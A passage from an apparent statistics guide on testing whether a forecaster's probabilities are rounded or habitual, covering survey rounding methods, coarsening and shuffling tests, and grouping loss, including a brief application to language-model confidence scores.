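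The test also needs a comparison forecaster who answered the same questions. Pitt and Hill's laboratory study is a good model. They suspected that a researcher had invented counts in groups of three by writing down the average he wanted and then choosing one number above it and one below. In 690 of his 1,343 groups, or 51 percent, one of the three counts equaled the group's rounded average. Honest counts also do this fairly often, so the figure means little without a comparison. Among colleagues who ran the same kind of experiment, 109 of 572 groups, or 19 percent, contained their rounded average.

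Comparing two forecasters only on questions that both answered prevents differences in the questions from affecting the result. The analyst measures the spread of each forecaster's probabilities on those questions, for example by the standard deviation, and takes the difference. To see how large a difference chance would produce, the analyst tosses a coin for each question, swaps the two forecasters' answers if it lands heads, and recalculates the difference, repeating this several thousand times. If the real difference is larger than nearly all the simulated ones, this shows that one forecaster uses a narrower range on identical questions. The same test works for the share of forecasts at 75%.

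The second forecaster must have answered at about the same time, since probabilities tend to move towards 0 or 100 as a question nears its end. The two must also be reasonably independent. Colleagues who trained together or read each other's forecasts may favour the same range, and comparing them won't reveal the habit. If one range is narrower than the other, the wider one could be the mistake, as when a careful forecaster looks timid beside a reckless one who answers 5 or 95 to everything.

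## Tests that compare one person's answers across many questions

When a forecaster often says 75 percent, counts alone cannot explain why, but the forecaster's other answers can help. Someone who says 30 percent might be rounding to the nearest 1, 5 or 10, but if they have also said 12 and 67, they are probably not rounding to tens. Survey economists use this idea to infer how each person rounds.

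### The coarsest grid that fits

*Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* proposed the standard method and applied it to the 2006 Health and Retirement Study, which had 38 questions about the chance of events such as losing a job or leaving an inheritance. Manski and Molinari first looked for the coarsest grid that fits all of a person's answers. The table shows their categories, with the shares that Giustinelli and colleagues later calculated for the 17,191 people in that year's survey.

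| Answers across the whole survey | Share of people |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5% |
| Only 0 or 100 | 1.9% |
| Only 0, 50 or 100, with at least one 50 | 2.3% |
| Only multiples of ten, with at least one besides 0, 50 and 100 | 26.3% |
| Only multiples of five, with at least one that is not a multiple of ten | 51.3% |
| Multiples of five, plus at least one answer from 1 to 4 or 96 to 99 | 11.7% |
| At least one other value, such as 23 | 3.9% |

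The second step replaces each answer with the interval of beliefs that would round to it. An answer of 30 becomes 25 to 35 if the person answers in multiples of 10, or 27.5 to 32.5 if they answer in multiples of 5. If the person only says 0, 50 or 100, an answer of 50 becomes 25 to 75.

Suppose a person gives four answers about personal finances: 5, 30, 60 and 85. All four are multiples of five, but 5 and 85 are not multiples of ten, so the method treats the person as rounding to fives. It replaces the answers with the intervals 2.5 to 7.5, 27.5 to 32.5, 57.5 to 62.5 and 82.5 to 87.5. The average answer is 45, but the average belief could be anywhere from 42.5 to 47.5, because the method makes no assumption about where in each interval the belief lies. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) treats such answers as one case of the general problem of how much an analyst can learn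 about a distribution from intervals.

Giustinelli and colleagues illustrate how treating rounded answers as exact can mislead an analyst. If two people round to the nearest 25 and their actual beliefs are 37 and 38 percent, they will report 25 and 50, so a trivial difference looks large. If their beliefs are 40 and 60 percent, both will report 50, and the analyst will miss a real difference.

A single unusual answer can determine how the method classifies a forecaster. In the example record, three-quarters of the 200 forecasts are multiples of five, but the method labels the forecaster a user of whole percentages because the other 50 are not. It would then treat each of the 60 forecasts at 75 as a belief within half a point of 75.

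The labels also depend on how many questions people answer. When Giustinelli and colleagues classified the 2006 respondents by only 12 of the questions, 34 percent had a multiple of five as their finest answer. When they used all 38 questions, the share rose to 51 percent, because the same people had more opportunities to give a finer number.

### Finer answers near 0 and 100

Giustinelli and colleagues combined the seven surveys from 2002 to 2014, which gave them much more data per person, with an average of 107 answers from each of about 28,000 people. They first drew 100 people at random and plotted each person's answers. Many seemed to use more finely spaced numbers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, so the team checked for this pattern in the whole sample.

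To do so, they divided the scale into a centre, from 25 to 75, and two tails. They classified each person's rounding in the tails and the centre separately, for questions about health, personal finances and the economy. A person now needed at least two sufficiently fine answers to count as using a finer grid, although one of them could come from another topic. The rule was stricter because an interval that is too narrow may miss the person's belief, while one that is too wide still contains it.

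| Rounding | Health | Personal finances | The economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer in the tails | 45.4% | 61.0% | 40.4% |
| The same in both | 32.6% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| Finer in the centre | 6.7% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Could not tell | 15.3% | 7.6% | 14.9% |

About half of the respondents therefore rounded more finely in the tails than in the centre, and only about 5 percent did the reverse. The person who answered 5, 30, 60 and 85 now counts as rounding to fives in the tails and tens in the centre. The 30 then represents a belief between 25 and 35, and the 60 a belief between 55 and 65, so the average belief could be anywhere from 41.25 to 48.75.

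The differences between topics are harder to interpret. People may give more precise answers about their own finances because they know more about them than about the economy. But they also answered an average of 66 questions about finances, compared with 19 about health and 22 about the economy. Someone who gives an answer that isn't a multiple of five on one question in fifty has about a 5 percent chance of doing so at least twice in 19 answers, and a 38 percent chance in 66. Some of the apparent precision about money may come from the larger number of questions.

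Any test that assumes one grid for the whole scale is unreliable when a forecaster rounds differently in the tails than in the centre. If the forecaster rounds to tens in the centre and fives in the tails, a neighbour comparison on a grid of fives will show a false heap at 60, as it does with other mixtures of tens and fives. Shuffling the final digits will also mislead, because a final 5 is common in the tails and absent from the centre.

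Rounding more coarsely in the centre than in the tails could also produce a heap at 75. Between 10 and 13 percent of the respondents, depending on the subject, used nothing finer than 25, 50 and 75 in the centre. If such a person rounds to fives in the tails, an answer of 75 covers beliefs from 62.5 to 77.5, while an answer of 80 covers only 77.5 to 82.5. With evenly spread beliefs, 75 would be three times as common as 80 without any habit of saying 75. In the example record it is four times as common, but that forecaster also said 70 fifteen times, which this rule would not produce. An analyst can allow for this by giving the null model separate grids for the tails and the centre. Economists have since used similar methods to study how professional forecasters round.

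### What 0, 50 and 100 may mean

Lillard and Willis (2001), in *Cognition and Wealth*, proposed that some round answers are not rounded beliefs at all. In the 1998 survey, an average of 52 percent of answers were 0 or 100 and another 15 percent were 50. They supposed that a person who is unsure of a probability has a range of possible values in mind, some more plausible than others. If $f(p)$ is the density that the person gives to each possible value $p$, standard decision theory uses the mean:

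$$\bar{p} = \int_0^1 p\,f(p)\,dp$$

Lillard and Willis conjectured that people answer with whichever of 0, 50 and 100 is closest to the mode, the probability they find most plausible. Hudomiet and Willis later used this idea to study survival expectations.

The mean and the mode can differ greatly. Suppose that $f(p) = 2(1-p)$. The mode, or most plausible value, is 0, but the mean is one-third. On the modal account this person says 0, whereas someone who rounded a belief of 33 percent to the nearest of 0, 50 and 100 would say 50. A researcher using the interval method would take the 0 to mean a belief between 0 and 25 percent, which excludes the mean.

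Lillard and Willis tested their account indirectly by calculating the share of each person's answers that were not 0, 50 or 100. People with a higher share held more of their savings in risky assets, and those assets grew faster. This fits the theory that vague beliefs make people cautious investors, but comfort with numbers might lead people both to give finer answers and to buy shares. Giustinelli and colleagues found that people with more education and higher scores on cognitive tests did give finer answers.

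An answer of 0 or 100 can also express a confident, correct belief. Such answers made up 76 percent of replies about leaving any inheritance, but only 9 percent of replies about whether mutual funds would rise in the next year. People often know whether they have anything to leave. If a person's score depends on which questions they were asked, it measures more than vagueness.

If people round to a fixed grid, someone who answers only 0, 50 or 100 to questions about the stock market should do the same for questions about their own retirement. Under the modal account, that person should give finer answers wherever their beliefs are more precise. Only about 4 percent of people used nothing but 0, 50 and 100 throughout the 2006 survey, so if the modal account is right, most people must have precise beliefs about at least some questions.

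Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin suggested in 1999 that some people say 50 to mean "I don't know". The right interval for such an answer is 0 to 100. One question in the Health and Retirement Study asked people about their chance of moving to a nursing home (within five years, for those aged 65 or over). Of the answers, 12 percent were 50 and 6.2 percent were 30, 40, 60 or 70, so 50 was nearly eight times as common as those four values were on average. This pattern would be expected if some of the 50s meant "I don't know", but very coarse rounding could also produce it.

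Gouret (2016), in *On Probabilistic Expectations and Rounding in Surveys*, found a way to check individual answers for very coarse rounding. The American Survey of Economic Expectations asked people to imagine investing $1,000 in a stock fund and to give the lowest and highest amounts it could be worth in a year. It then asked for the chance that the investment would be worth more than certain amounts. Someone who had answered $950 and $1,200 was first asked for the chance that it would be worth more than $900. The answer should be close to 100 percent, since $900 is below their own lowest figure. An answer of 95 might be slightly rounded, but an answer of 50 contradicts the range they had just given.

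People do not always mean "lowest possible" literally. In an earlier study, respondents gave a median chance of 20 percent that their income would fall below the lowest figure they had called possible. Gouret allowed for this and still found that more than half of the answers of 50 percent were very coarsely rounded, as were many other multiples of ten. This held for questions about shares, income and Social Security benefits. Careless answers would cause some of the same contradictions, but the finding suggests that an interval of 25 to 35 for an answer of 30 is sometimes too narrow.

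Manski and Molinari got a similar result by asking people what they had meant. After 552 members of an American survey panel gave their chance of living to 75, 288 said they had been rounding or approximating. Of these, 248 gave the range they had in mind, which averaged 17.6 percentage points wide. Rounding to the nearest ten would imply an interval only ten points wide.

These errors may matter little for averages over a whole population. Kleinjans and van Soest (2014), in *Rounding, focal point answers and nonresponse to subjective probability questions*, modelled rounding, uninformative 50s and missing answers together, using six questions from the Health and Retirement Study. Some people were persistently more likely than others to give an uninformative 50, and such answers mattered for some of the questions. Allowing for all three behaviours did not greatly change the estimated distribution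 of beliefs, but one forecaster's 50 can still be hard to interpret.

### Mixtures of rounded and exact answers

An analyst can estimate what share of the answers were rounded instead of choosing one grid for each person. The statistical theory comes from Heitjan and Rubin's 1991 work on *coarse data*. Data are coarse when the analyst knows only that the true value lies in some set, such as the interval from 72.5 to 77.5.

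The theory is much simpler under a condition called *coarsening at random*. Giustinelli and colleagues explain that this condition requires every true value inside a set to be equally likely to lead the analyst to observe that set. For example, a forecaster who believes the probability is 73 percent must be as likely to round to 75 as one who believes it is 77 percent. If the condition holds, the analyst can work with the intervals and ignore why some answers were rounded and others weren't.

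The coarsening-at-random condition is doubtful near 0 and 100 percent. Beliefs of 3 and 7 percent both round to 5, but a forecaster may be more likely to report the 3 exactly, because rounding it to 5 raises the stated risk by two-thirds. The condition also fails if a forecaster states low confidence exactly and rounds high confidence up. Giustinelli and colleagues do not assume coarsening at random, and their method allows a person's rounding to differ across parts of the scale.

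The economist Carola Binder published a simple mixture model in 2017 for households' forecasts of inflation. It has two types of respondent. Very uncertain people answer in multiples of five, and more certain people answer in whole numbers. The same structure works for the separate answers of one forecaster:

$$P(y) = r\,g_5(y) + (1-r)\,g_1(y)$$

Here $r$ is the share of answers that the forecaster rounded to a multiple of five, $g_5$ is the distribution of those answers, and $g_1$ is the distribution of answers given to the nearest whole percent. An answer of 75 could come from either distribution, but an answer of 72 must come from $g_1$. The analyst chooses the $r$, $g_5$ and $g_1$ that make the actual answers most probable.

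A rough estimate for the example record needs only one assumption, that a fifth of the unrounded answers happen to fall on multiples of five. Since 75 percent of all the forecasts are multiples of five,

$$r + 0.2(1-r) = 0.75$$

This gives $r = 0.6875$, so the forecaster rounded about 69 percent of the forecasts, or 137 to 138. Of the remaining 62 or 63, about 12 fell on a multiple of five by chance and 50 did not. This describes the record much better than calling the forecaster a user of whole percentages. If the 200 forecasts are independent, the estimate has a range of about 61 to 76 percent from chance variation alone.

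Binder treated the share of people who rounded their answers as a measure of how uncertain the public was about inflation. But that share doesn't show why people rounded. In Dovern and Glas's survey of German households, uncertainty was only one of several reasons people gave for rounding.

The estimate also leaves the heap at 75 unexplained. An analyst could add a third component for forecasts that default to 75 whatever the forecaster believes. If 15 of the 60 forecasts at 75 are ordinary, like those at 70 and 80, the other 45, or 22.5 percent of the record, would belong to this component. But a cluster of genuine beliefs near 75 would fit the counts equally well.

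### How stable a person's rounding is

All of these methods assume that people round similarly across questions. Giustinelli and colleagues checked this by classifying people in successive surveys, using the same 12 questions each time. Between 2002 and 2004, 41 percent of people stayed in the same category, out of seven, and 79 percent either stayed or moved to an adjacent one. They call this stability remarkable.

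The figures are less impressive when compared with chance, because two of the categories were very common. If people's categories in 2002 and 2004 had been unrelated, about 30 percent would still have matched, and about 70 percent would have been the same or adjacent. Rounding habits clearly persist, but a category based on a dozen questions is a poor predictor of how a person will round two years later. Part of the instability comes from the method, since a single answer with finer rounding is enough to change a person's category.

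The number of questions needed depends on which grids the analyst wants to distinguish. Someone who spreads their answers evenly across whole percentages has less than a 0.2 percent chance of giving four multiples of five in a row. But someone who rounds to fives has about a one in sixteen chance of giving four multiples of ten in a row, and about a one in a thousand chance of giving ten in a row.

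For a single forecaster, the simplest way to check whether rounding changed over time is to compare the estimated share of rounded answers in the earlier and later halves of the record. The example record has 100 forecasts in each half, so the two estimates would have to differ by about 15 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation, and a smaller change could easily go unnoticed.

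### Whether 75 returns on every topic

A forecaster who answers 75% out of habit should do so regardless of topic, so an analyst can group the questions by topic and compare the share of 75% answers in each group.

Suppose the example record contains 80 questions about elections, 70 about prices and 50 about wars. 75s make up 30 percent of all answers, so an equal share on every topic would mean 24, 21 and 15 of them. If the actual numbers are 50, 5 and 5, the chi-squared statistic, calculated over both the 75s and the other answers, is about 67. When the shares differ only by chance, it exceeds 6.0 just 5 percent of the time. Most of the 75s would then come from election questions, and the analyst should first check whether those questions resembled one another.

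If the numbers are close to 24, 21 and 15, a general habit becomes more plausible. It is not certain, because each topic might happen to contain the same share of events with a three in four chance. The analyst should choose the topics before looking at the answers, to avoid false alarms.

The Health and Retirement Study shows why it matters how often a value appears on each question, as well as whether it recurs across questions. On all 53 questions that Giustinelli and colleagues examined, 25 and 75 together were more common than 35, 45, 55 and 65 together. The topics ranged from nursing homes to the stock market, so the preference is not confined to one kind of event. But 25 and 75 made up 13 percent of answers about staying free of serious mental problems until age 75, and only 1.3 percent of answers about leaving any inheritance. People who said 25 or 75 at random would not produce such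 a difference. It fits better with people rounding to quarters, and so answering 25 or 75 only when their beliefs are near those values.

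## Tests that also use what happened

Once an analyst knows the outcomes, they can check whether the differences between a forecaster's probabilities are informative. If events given 73 percent happened no more often than events given 70 percent, the extra precision carried no information. The analyst can also check whether some of the events given 75 percent were predictably more likely than others. If the forecaster was only rounding to the nearest five, those differences should be small, but a habit of saying 75 can leave large ones.

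### The coarsening test

The coarsening test rounds a record of forecasts more coarsely and measures how much its Brier score worsens. Friedman and colleagues used it to examine a common view among intelligence analysts, who often write "likely" rather than a number because they doubt that anyone can judge political risks more finely. Their data were the Good Judgment Project's forecasts, which covered 380 yes/no questions. The procedure has four steps:

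1. Divide the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins.
2. Replace each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With three equal bins, every forecast above 67 percent becomes 83.3. A forecast exactly on a boundary, such as 50 percent with two bins, goes up or down at random.
3. For each question, calculate a group's average Brier score before and after the rounding, and take the percentage change.
4. Find the mean and median of these changes over all the questions.

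If a group's average score on a question rises from 0.160 to 0.200, for example, the loss on that question is 25 percent.

The third step uses the question as the unit of analysis, because thousands of forecasts about one election share a single outcome. This reduces the sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions, a choice that Friedman and colleagues describe as deliberately conservative. It also gives less weight to the easy forecasts that people enter just before a question closes.

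The bins correspond to ways intelligence reports express uncertainty. The two-bin scheme matches verbs such as "we judge", which imply only that a statement is probably true. The three-bin scheme matches low, moderate and high confidence, and the seven-bin scheme matches the official list of probability phrases. The table shows how much rounding to equal bins worsened the Brier score. Superforecasters are the 2 percent of participants who performed best in a tournament year.

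| Group | Two bins | Three bins | Seven bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters, mean | 31.4% | 11.8% | 1.9% |
| All forecasters, median | 22.1% | 7.3% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters, mean | 562.0% | 236.1% | 40.4% |
| Superforecasters, median | 141.7% | 54.7% | 10.2% |

The medians are the better guide for superforecasters, because a few very easy questions can dominate an average of percentage increases. A forecaster who gives 98 percent to an event that happens scores 0.0004. With two bins, the 98 becomes 75 and the score becomes 0.0625, more than 150 times as high. The superforecasters' average score of 0.093 can't itself have risen by 562 percent, because that would take it to about 0.62, and a forecast of 25 or 75 never scores worse than 0.5625.

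Rounding to two bins made scores 15 percent worse on average even for the weakest group, untrained people who worked alone. Rounding to seven bins made their scores only 0.5 percent worse. The official list of phrases has narrower categories at the ends of the scale than seven equal bins do, and rounding to it made scores an average of 0.7 percent worse across all forecasters. This small loss was consistent. *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), an earlier draft with 288 questions, reports that rounding to the official categories made the score worse on 72 percent of them.

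Seven-bin rounding hurt superforecasters' scores most at the ends of the scale. It worsened them by an average of 86 percent in the highest and lowest bins, but by only 2 percent for forecasts near 50. For all forecasters together, the median score in the end bins improved by 0.5 percent. Rounding to midpoints turns a forecast of 100 percent into about 93, which helps anyone who says 100 too often. The test therefore measures the effect of this shift towards the middle as well as the loss of information. An analyst can reduce the shift by replacing each forecast with the average forecast in its bin instead of the midpoint. In the 2015 draft, the losses were smaller for most groups with this method but remained statistically significant.

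Friedman and colleagues also estimated how finely each person could distinguish probabilities. They rounded the person's forecasts into more and more bins until the median loss was no longer significantly greater than zero. Superforecasters needed 11.3 bins on average (standard deviation 5.6), or steps of about nine percentage points. Their statistical model implies that an otherwise average forecaster outside that group would need between three and four bins.

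People who used finer numbers did not have higher thresholds. In the model, the share of a person's forecasts that were not multiples of ten had a slightly negative estimated effect, which was not significant. Someone who says 73 and 68 may therefore be no better at distinguishing probabilities than someone who says 70 both times. But the model compared people with similar Brier scores, so if finer numbers improve the score, the comparison would hide part of their benefit.

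Thresholds were higher for people who had better scores, had received an hour of training, had worked in teams or had answered more questions. Education, numeracy and thinking style made no clear difference. Friedman and colleagues point out that the effect of answering more questions is ambiguous, because a longer record makes it easier to detect a small loss. A threshold of four bins may mean that a forecaster can't make finer distinctions or that they haven't answered many questions.

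When forecasts are clustered, the result of rounding them depends on where the bins fall. Suppose a forecaster uses only 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 percent. These are the midpoints of five equal bins, so rounding to those midpoints changes nothing. Rounding to ten bins distorts the forecasts more, even though the scale is finer, because the midpoints are 5, 15, 25 and so on, and every forecast falls on a boundary and moves by five points.

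### Why fine grids are hard to test

The cost of rounding is easy to calculate for a forecaster whose beliefs are calibrated. Misstating the true chance by $e$ adds $e^2$ to the expected Brier score, and rounding to a grid of width $w$ moves a belief by at most $w/2$ in either direction. If beliefs spread evenly between the grid points, all movements in that range are equally common, and the average cost is

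$$\frac{1}{w}\int_{-w/2}^{w/2} e^2\,de = \frac{w^2}{12}$$

For multiples of five, $w$ is 0.05 and the cost is about 0.0002. Halving the width of the grid cuts the cost by three-quarters.

For seven equal bins, the formula gives a loss of 0.0017, about 1.1 percent of the forecasters' average score of 0.153. Friedman and colleagues measured a median loss of 1.2 percent. For two bins, the formula gives about 14 percent, well below the 22 percent they measured. Many of the real forecasts were near 0 or 100 percent, as far as possible from the bin midpoints of 25 and 75.

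An analyst has to distinguish this small loss of accuracy from luck in the outcomes. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, gives a limit on that luck. If two sets of forecasts for the same $N$ independent events have a root-mean-square difference of $\delta$, the difference between their average Brier scores has a standard deviation of at most $\delta/\sqrt{N}$. The standard deviation is very close to that limit when each event has a chance near 50 percent.

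In a coarsening test, the original and rounded forecasts are the two sets, so $\delta^2$ is $w^2/12$. The expected loss is also $\delta^2$. Dividing it by the standard deviation gives

$$\frac{\delta^2}{\delta/\sqrt{N}} = \delta\sqrt{N}$$

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the loss with a one-sided test at the 5 percent level, this ratio must be about 2.49. The required number of forecasts is therefore

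$$N \approx \frac{2.49^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{74}{w^2}$$

| Grid | Average cost in Brier score | Independent forecasts needed near 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Whole percentages | 0.000008 | about 740,000 |
| Multiples of five | 0.0002 | about 30,000 |
| Multiples of ten | 0.0008 | about 7,400 |
| Seven bins | 0.0017 | about 3,600 |
| Three bins | 0.009 | about 670 |
| Two bins | 0.02 | about 300 |

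The figures in the last two rows are rough, because beliefs that fill such wide bins can't all be near 50 percent. They still show that a record of 200 forecasts, like the example record, is barely long enough to detect even rounding to two values. An individual forecaster is unlikely to answer the 30,000 questions needed to test for rounding to multiples of five.

Luck matters less for probabilities near 0 or 100 percent. When a superforecaster correctly says 1 percent, rounding the forecast to a higher midpoint worsens the score almost every time. For events with a chance near 90 percent, about 11,000 forecasts would be enough to test multiples of five. The smaller role of luck probably helps explain how Friedman and colleagues could measure thresholds as fine as 11.3 bins for people who had answered at most a few hundred questions.

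MacKay gives an example of how long luck can hide a much larger error. In his example, one forecaster knows the true probabilities, all 50 percent, and another is always ten points off. The worse forecaster still has a 16 percent chance of getting the better score over 100 questions, and a 2 percent chance over 400. Most of a forecaster's score is also unavoidable. *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* reports a simulation that used a logarithmic penalty instead of the Brier score. A forecaster who always stated the true probabilities had an average penalty of 0.501, while the one with the most random error had 0.581.

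### When a test finds no loss

In an earlier analysis of the Good Judgment Project, rounding to the nearest ten measurably worsened superforecasters' scores, but rounding to the nearest five did not. Rounding to the nearest ten did not measurably worsen other forecasters' scores. *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty* (Lewis, 2020) argues that rounding probably did worsen scores in the last two cases, but by too little to detect. The sample sizes above support this.

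Lewis doubts that people think in a set of evenly spaced probabilities that grows with skill. It seems likelier that every judgment contains some error, which shrinks with skill. A forecaster who can't reliably tell a 42 percent chance from a 43 percent chance may still put the likelier event higher slightly more often than not. Someone torn between 10 and 15 may say 12, and rounding loses that information. Lewis also notes that measured losses from rounding grow with both the width of the bins and the skill of the forecaster, as expected if small losses are going undetected. The post recommends stating the exact number and, separately, how far it would likely move after more thought.

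A little algebra makes the point more strongly. Suppose that the forecasts in a bin spread evenly across it and are right on average, and that the true chance rises by $b$ points for each point that the stated number rises. Replacing them all with the midpoint changes the expected Brier score by

$$(2b-1)\,\frac{w^2}{12}$$

When $b$ is 1, the stated differences are accurate and rounding causes its full loss of accuracy. When $b$ is one-half, rounding causes exactly no loss. So if events given 78% happen only one percentage point more often than events given 76%, the forecaster would show no loss from rounding, even with unlimited data, although the digits carry information about a real difference that the forecaster has exaggerated.

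The same formula counts against another of Lewis's claims, that rounding should never be expected to improve accuracy. Rounding improves the score if $b$ is below one-half, and when the digits are pure noise, the improvement is $w^2/12$. A worse score after rounding is good evidence that the finer numbers carry information. If the score doesn't get worse, the digits could be half-accurate, pure noise whose effect was hidden by luck, or anything in between.

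### Adding noise and shuffling digits

niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, calls methods based on rounding probabilities "hot flaming garbage". One complaint is that rounding can improve a small record by accident. If a forecast of 75 becomes 77 and the event happens, the score gets better. Rounding also treats the difference between 51 and 55 percent as equal to the difference between 96 and 99.99999, although the latter claims far more certainty.

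The alternative is to add random noise to the forecasts and see how much their score worsens. The analyst adds a random number to each forecast's *log-odds*, $\ell = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are 0 at 50 percent and grow without limit in magnitude as the probability approaches 0 or 100 percent. The analyst then converts the results back to probabilities, scores them, and repeats the process many times with different random numbers. niplav used the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, and looked for the width of noise at which the average score had worsened by 0.01.

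| Source of forecasts | Width of noise |
|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site | 1.19 |
| Good Judgment Project, prediction markets | 1.28 |
| PredictionBook, a site for recording personal predictions | 1.32 |
| Good Judgment Project, individual forecasts | 1.50 |

niplav calls the units bits, but the worked examples use natural logarithms. A width of 1.2 means that the noise can be up to 0.6 in either direction, so a forecast of 50 percent may become anything from 35 to 65, and one of 90 percent anything from 83 to 94. niplav treats a smaller width as a sign of greater precision, and so concludes that Metaculus was the most precise of the four.

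The post acknowledges that the method is slow and that the 0.01 threshold is arbitrary. It also has a problem that the post does not discuss, which is that the result doesn't depend on the outcomes. With $o$ for the outcome, coded 1 or 0 as in the Brier score, the logarithmic score is

$$o\,\ell - \ln(1+e^{\ell})$$

Noise that averages zero leaves the first term unchanged on average, and the second term does not contain the outcome, so the expected loss is the same whether the forecaster was right or wrong. It depends only on how extreme the forecasts are, and someone who answered 50 percent to every question would appear the most precise, with a width of about 1.0. The table mainly shows that some sources have more forecasts near 0 and 100 than others. Adding noise directly to the probabilities and scoring them with the Brier score has the same fault.

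To test whether the finer digits of forecasts carry information, an analyst has to remove that information rather than add noise. One way is to shuffle the forecasts within each bin. For example, the analyst randomly reassigns all the forecasts from 70 to 74 percent among the same questions. This keeps every number and breaks only the link between the finer digits and the questions. If the digits are meaningless, the original score should be similar to a typical shuffled score.

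If the digits are accurate, shuffling them worsens the score twice as much as rounding to the midpoint does, with about the same random variation in the comparison. The shuffling test therefore needs only a quarter as many forecasts, or about 7,400 if the forecasts are near 50 percent and the bins are five points wide. It also detects digits that exaggerate real differences, which a coarsening test can miss. Lewis states the same idea as a prediction that events a superforecaster puts at any given percentage will happen more often than events put one point lower.

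A forecaster who gives only multiples of five has no finer digits to shuffle or round off. Getting more exact numbers from that forecaster requires an experiment.

### Whether one number covers different chances

Rounding, noise and shuffling cannot explain the 60 forecasts at 75 percent in the example record, because those forecasts are identical. An analyst needs a signal from outside the record, such as a prediction market price, to find out whether the forecast events were equally likely.

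Suppose the analyst looks up each event's price on the day of the forecast and splits the 60 events into a lower-priced half and a higher-priced half.

| Market price at the time of the forecast | Forecasts at 75 percent | Events that happened | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half | 30 | 15 | 50% |
| Higher half | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| All | 60 | 43 | 72% |

The overall record looks calibrated. If every event had a 75 percent chance, about 45 should have happened, with a standard deviation of 3.4, so 43 is unremarkable. But the two halves are very different. With $f_1$ and $f_2$ for their frequencies, $n_1$ and $n_2$ for their sizes, and $\bar f$ for the overall frequency,

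$$z = \frac{f_2-f_1}{\sqrt{\bar f(1-\bar f)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}} \approx 3.7$$

If the price had told the analyst nothing, so large a gap would occur fewer than one time in 2,000.

Ordinary rounding is far too small to explain the observed 43-point gap between the two halves. If the forecaster had calibrated beliefs and rounded them to the nearest five, the true frequencies of the halves could differ by at most five points. Rounding to the nearest 25 would allow a difference of up to 25 points. The observed gap is about 1.8 standard errors above that, so very coarse rounding is a poor explanation, but possible.

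The test works with 60 forecasts because the difference is so large. If the true chances in the two halves were 65 and 85 percent, the analyst would need about 110 forecasts of 75 percent for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If they were 72.5 and 77.5 percent, the analyst would need about 1,850. These figures assume independent events. If the events are related, the analyst should again resample by question or by family of questions.

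Forecasting 75 percent for all 60 events gave an average Brier score of 0.204, which is worse than the 0.156 the forecaster would have scored by stating each half's actual frequency, 50 and 93 percent. The difference of 0.048 is more than 200 times the increase expected from rounding to multiples of five. About 0.001 of it comes from saying 75 percent when the overall frequency was 72 percent, and 0.047 from giving both halves the same forecast.

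Statisticians call this second part the *grouping loss*. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, developed a way to estimate it for machine-learning systems that give a confidence score with each answer. They illustrate it with a calibrated medical test that gives a group of people a 60 percent risk of cancer. In one subgroup everybody may have cancer, while in another only 20 percent do. For the Brier score, the grouping loss is the average variance of the true chances among cases with the same stated probability $S$:

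$$\text{grouping loss} = E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Q \mid S)\big]$$

Here $Q$ is the true chance of an event, given everything that could have informed the forecast, and $E$ is an average over all the forecasts. Nobody can observe $Q$, but any division of the cases into groups gives a lower bound on the loss. This is because the total variance is the variance between groups plus the variance within them, and an analyst can measure only the variance between groups. In the example, some events in the lower half may have had a 30 percent chance and others 70 percent, which would make the true loss larger than the measured one.

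Small samples exaggerate the measured loss because two groups will differ a little by luck. Perez-Lebel and colleagues derived a correction that subtracts the amount expected from luck. For the 60 forecasts, it lowers the part due to grouping from 0.047 to about 0.045.

Heaps make the calculation easier because the forecasts in each one are identical, as in a group at exactly 75 percent. When a system gives thousands of different scores, an analyst has to pool similar ones, such as everything from 0.70 to 0.80. The cases in each pool then differ partly because their scores differ, and Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that this inflates the estimate unless the analyst allows for it. Language models' heaps can be very large. In *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026), a median of 58 percent of cases shared one level of confidence, with 25 and 75 percent counted as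 the same level.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues found substantial grouping loss in most of the 15 image-recognition systems they tested on paintings, toys, tattoos and other unusual pictures. They found little or none on ordinary photographs. A system for sorting text by topic also showed grouping loss on unfamiliar topics, but they found no evidence of it on the topics used in its training. Correcting the overall calibration did not remove the loss.

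Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the idea to a language model, Mistral-7B. They asked it for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and calculated its confidence from how well repeated answers agreed. The confidence scores were close to calibrated overall. Within nationalities, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for nearly all the Indian and Chinese people, so the same score corresponded to different accuracy in different groups. Nationality served the same purpose as the market price in the example, although these confidence scores were calculated rather than stated by the model.

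### What the outside signal must satisfy

The test assumes that the signal was available when the forecaster made the forecast. Prices from a week later reflect news that nobody had at the time, so they would help separate the events that happened from those that didn't even if every forecast of 75 had been the best possible at the time. Each price therefore needs a timestamp no later than the forecast's. If the price existed but the forecaster couldn't see it, for instance because it was on a private market, the test shows only that better information existed somewhere.

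Knowing that a signal was available doesn't explain why the forecaster ignored it. The forecaster may say 75 out of habit or may never have looked at the market. The rest of the record can help distinguish these explanations. If the forecaster's other numbers rise and fall with the market price, the forecaster was using much of the same information as the market for those forecasts, and the unchanging 75 looks more like a habit. If none of the numbers follow the price, ignorance of the market is the simpler explanation.

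The analyst should choose the signal and the dividing line before looking at the outcomes, to avoid false alarms. Perez-Lebel and colleagues searched for informative groups by computer, but they chose the groups using one part of the data and measured the differences between them using a separate part.

This approach is also the closest to a direct test for a comfort zone. Suppose a forecaster never goes above 65 percent. Among the events given 65 percent, those with lower market prices might happen 66 percent of the time and those with higher prices 97 percent. In that case, the forecaster stopped at 65 even when the available evidence supported a much higher number. If the questions were really close to even, no signal available at the time should predict such a difference. A calibrated nine-day rain forecast would therefore pass the test even if its probabilities stayed within a narrow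 range.

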